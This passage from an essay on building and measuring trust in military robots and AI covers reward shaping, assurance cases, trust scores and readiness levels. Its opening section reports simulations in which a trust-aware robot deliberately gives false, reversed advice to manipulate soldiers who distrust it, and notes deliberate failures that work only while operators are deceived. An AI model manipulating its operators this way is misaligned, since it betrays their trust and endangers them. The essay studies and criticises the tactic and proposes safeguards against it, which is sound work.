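Later simulations produced worse behaviour. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Guo, Shi and Yang found that a robot would manipulate people if it assumed that those who distrusted it would do the opposite of what it advised. Suppose trust is 30 percent and the robot wants a soldier to go without heavy protective gear. The soldier will do so 30 percent of the time if the robot advises it, but 70 percent of the time if the robot advises wearing the gear. The false advice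 also lowers trust, so the same tactic works better next time. *ToP-ToM* (2023) found the same strategy in a simulated "cheat game" when the robot's planning ignored trust.

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) proposed a remedy in the US Air Force-funded paper *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*. They give each state of trust a value Φ and add a bonus of γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the robot's reward after each round, where γ slightly discounts later rewards. Over a whole mission, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the first and last values of Φ. By limiting how much the last value can vary, designers can guarantee that the robot gives up at most a chosen amount of task reward, ε.

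In a simulated search of a town, the robot estimated a 6 percent chance of danger at the first site. With ε at zero, it gave false advice when trust was low. With ε at 30, it gave honest advice over a wider range of trust levels, and with ε at 300, in most cases. The simulation assumed that people who distrust the robot do the opposite of what it advises, but real soldiers might ignore it.

The bonus also rewards the robot for being trusted, so it encourages honesty only if people find out whether the advice was right. For military use, a rule that the robot must never give advice it believes to be false would be safer, because the robot could not give up honesty for a higher reward. Designers would still need to measure the rule's drawbacks.

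Robots like these don't have to manipulate anyone. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a similar model for a supervisor who can take over from a robot, and the robot could use its estimate of trust to decide when to offer the supervisor control. A useful test is whether the plan would still work if the operator knew about it. An operator who knows that a robot is starting with easy tasks can still learn from watching it, but deliberate failures and reversed advice work only while the operator is deceived.

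### Can engineers build trust in?

Making a robot honest does not produce every kind of trust that an army needs. Tate argues that design and testing alone cannot produce any of the important kinds, because different people need different things. These people include operators, commanders, Congress, which wants a reason to pay for the system, and the public, which wants to know that its use is ethical. Tate contrasts trust with the durability of a garment or the accuracy of a watch, which makers can produce in their own workshops. To build trust, developers often have to find out by trial and error which information and ways of working help the machine's users.

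Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger (2016), whom Tate quotes, take the opposing view that trust has to be part of the design from the start. They propose a "Trust V" method in which engineers carry out trust-building activities at every stage of development. They think trust, like quality, cannot be added to a finished system. Konaev and colleagues likewise describe research on building in trust through features that make a system more reliable or easier to understand.

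Design clearly affects trust. Test pilots trusted the F-16 system largely because it avoided false alarms, and no briefing could have made up for constant interruptions. Tate accepts that hardware and software choices matter, and adds that changing the training or displays later generally cannot fix a badly designed partnership between people and a machine. The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether good design is enough.

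Tate's argument is more convincing. Pilots' trust in the same F-16 system was very different in its first and third years with squadrons. Engineers improved the system in that time, but pilots also learned what it did. This means involving operators early, while the design can still change. It also means reserving money for training and trials after engineers have finished, rather than spending it all on features, so that the project can find out how ordinary crews use them.

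### Assurance cases

Tate suggests using assurance cases instead of talking about "trust" in general. An assurance case is a set of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. Safety and cybersecurity engineers routinely use these cases, and international standards bodies have adopted them. Each case includes a claim, the arguments for it and the evidence behind each argument, so testers know what evidence to collect.

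For the vehicle-labelling software, the claim might be: "This unit may use the software to choose which vehicles to watch, but not which to attack." Using Tate's three conditions for trustworthiness, a short case with invented results could look like this:

| Argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| It labels vehicles well when its links work | 920 of 1,000 labels were right, so its true accuracy is probably between 90 and 94 percent | New kinds of vehicle |
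| It does not give unmarked bad labels under jamming | A warning appeared in 294 of 300 jammed trials | A type of jamming missing from the trials |
| Ordinary operators use it correctly | 40 operators accepted only 72 of 800 labels that carried the warning | A few operators who ignore the warning |

The third argument relies on an average of 9 percent, which could mean that most operators occasionally accepted a label despite the warning. It could also mean that four operators each accepted 18 of their 20 labels and the other 36 accepted none. In that case the army should retrain those four, and redesigning the warning for everyone would waste money.

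An assurance case also shows when further testing has stopped being useful. Another 1,000 trials with working links would narrow the range in the first row, but wouldn't show how the system performs against an unfamiliar jammer. Razin and Alexander note that testers cannot gather evidence for every situation, so part of the case has to be an argument that the remaining risks are manageable. Developers who want approval may be too quick to call those risks manageable, so someone who gains nothing from approval should look for flaws in the case before the commander reads it.

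### Trust scores and readiness levels

A full assurance case is a lot for a soldier to read before a patrol, so a single score is attractive. Anderson and Mun (2021), in *Technology Trust*, propose a score from 0 to 300, with up to 100 points each for a machine's hardware, algorithms and links. They modelled it on the US Marine Corps fitness test to make it feel familiar. The score is meant to stand in for experience, which is slow, expensive and dangerous to acquire. Their interviews with serving and former military personnel suggest that replacing experience would be hard, because interviewees considered hands-on experience critical and a team's opinion of a machine equally important.

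Adding the scores for the three parts can hide a serious weakness in one of them. A drone that scores 95 for hardware, 95 for algorithms and 20 for links gets 210, the same total as a drone that scores 70 for each, although the first may be useless under jamming. Balis and O'Neill suggest multiplying instead. In their scheme, overall trust depends on five things, including the data and the purpose for which people use the AI, and it is zero if trust in any one of them is zero. Multiplication exposes a complete failure, but an operator still can't tell from the total which labels to doubt.

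Anderson and Mun planned to test whether the score changed people's trust and their intention to use a machine, but the paper reports no results. It also excludes the effect of inaccurate scores, which is a serious omission because a false score that raised soldiers' intention to use a bad drone would count as a success in the planned experiment. A better experiment would give some soldiers accurate scores and others inaccurate ones, then measure how often each group followed the machine's mistakes.

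*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) offers a scale that requires experience with the system. It rates a spacecraft's autonomy and people's trust in it separately, from 1 to 9, so that high trust in an immature system shows up as overconfidence. The trust levels start with the system's designer and move on to testers. At level 5, an operator finds the system acceptable and understandable in simulation. Levels 6 and 7 require operators to judge it in more realistic settings, level 8 adds conditions known to cause errors, and level 9 requires acceptance throughout the community of operators.

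This works as a record of who has tried a system and where. It would identify software that operators had used only with working links, because such software could not reach level 8. But acceptance by everyone is a poor final test, since a whole community can be wrong. Many people who ran Patriot before 2003 would have called it acceptable. The highest level should also require operators to predict the system's errors correctly.

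Hobbs and colleagues also describe less risky ways to gain experience. One is to let a system decide what it would do without letting it act. Engineers used this approach with AEGIS, software that picks scientific targets for Mars rovers. They first sent it to a rover that had been on Mars for almost six years, when a mistake would matter less, and let it take more steps by itself as their confidence grew. Spacecraft can similarly practise a close approach while actually 50 km apart. An army could run its labelling software for a month without showing operators the results, then compare its labels with theirs. This would test the software at little risk, but it would not show how operators behave once they can see its labels.

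### A procedure for deciding

Before paying for any of these measures, an army could work through the following steps:

1. Name the decision that more or less trust should change, such as whether operators accept a label when the links are working. If their estimates of the software already match its record and they still avoid it, look for another cause, such as an order or a heavy workload.

2. Measure the machine and the operators separately in each condition, including those an enemy would create. An army that had never tested its software under jamming would expect the campaign for 90 percent reliance to succeed.

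3. List the options that need no extra trust. The unit could switch the machine off, use it only in good conditions or give a person more control.

4. For each proposal, write down whether it improves the machine, what operators know about it or how they feel about it. Pay for the last only if the machine does better than the operators in the conditions they will meet and they still avoid it after seeing the evidence.

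5. Estimate the gain in each condition, subtract the costs of delay, attention and detectable messages, and find the break-even point. If jamming could affect anywhere from 30 to 45 percent of cases, raising reliance everywhere could gain or lose about one point. A better estimate of jamming would then be a better purchase than the campaign.

6. Try the measure with a few ordinary crews, and agree beforehand which result would end the spending. Count how often they follow the machine's mistakes as well as how often they use it.

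7. Give the approval an expiry date. Balis and O'Neill suggest a duty of "continuing trustworthiness", like the checks that keep aircraft airworthy. For the labelling software, the unit would repeat the relevant tests after an update, after a change of crews or when the enemy starts using a new jammer.
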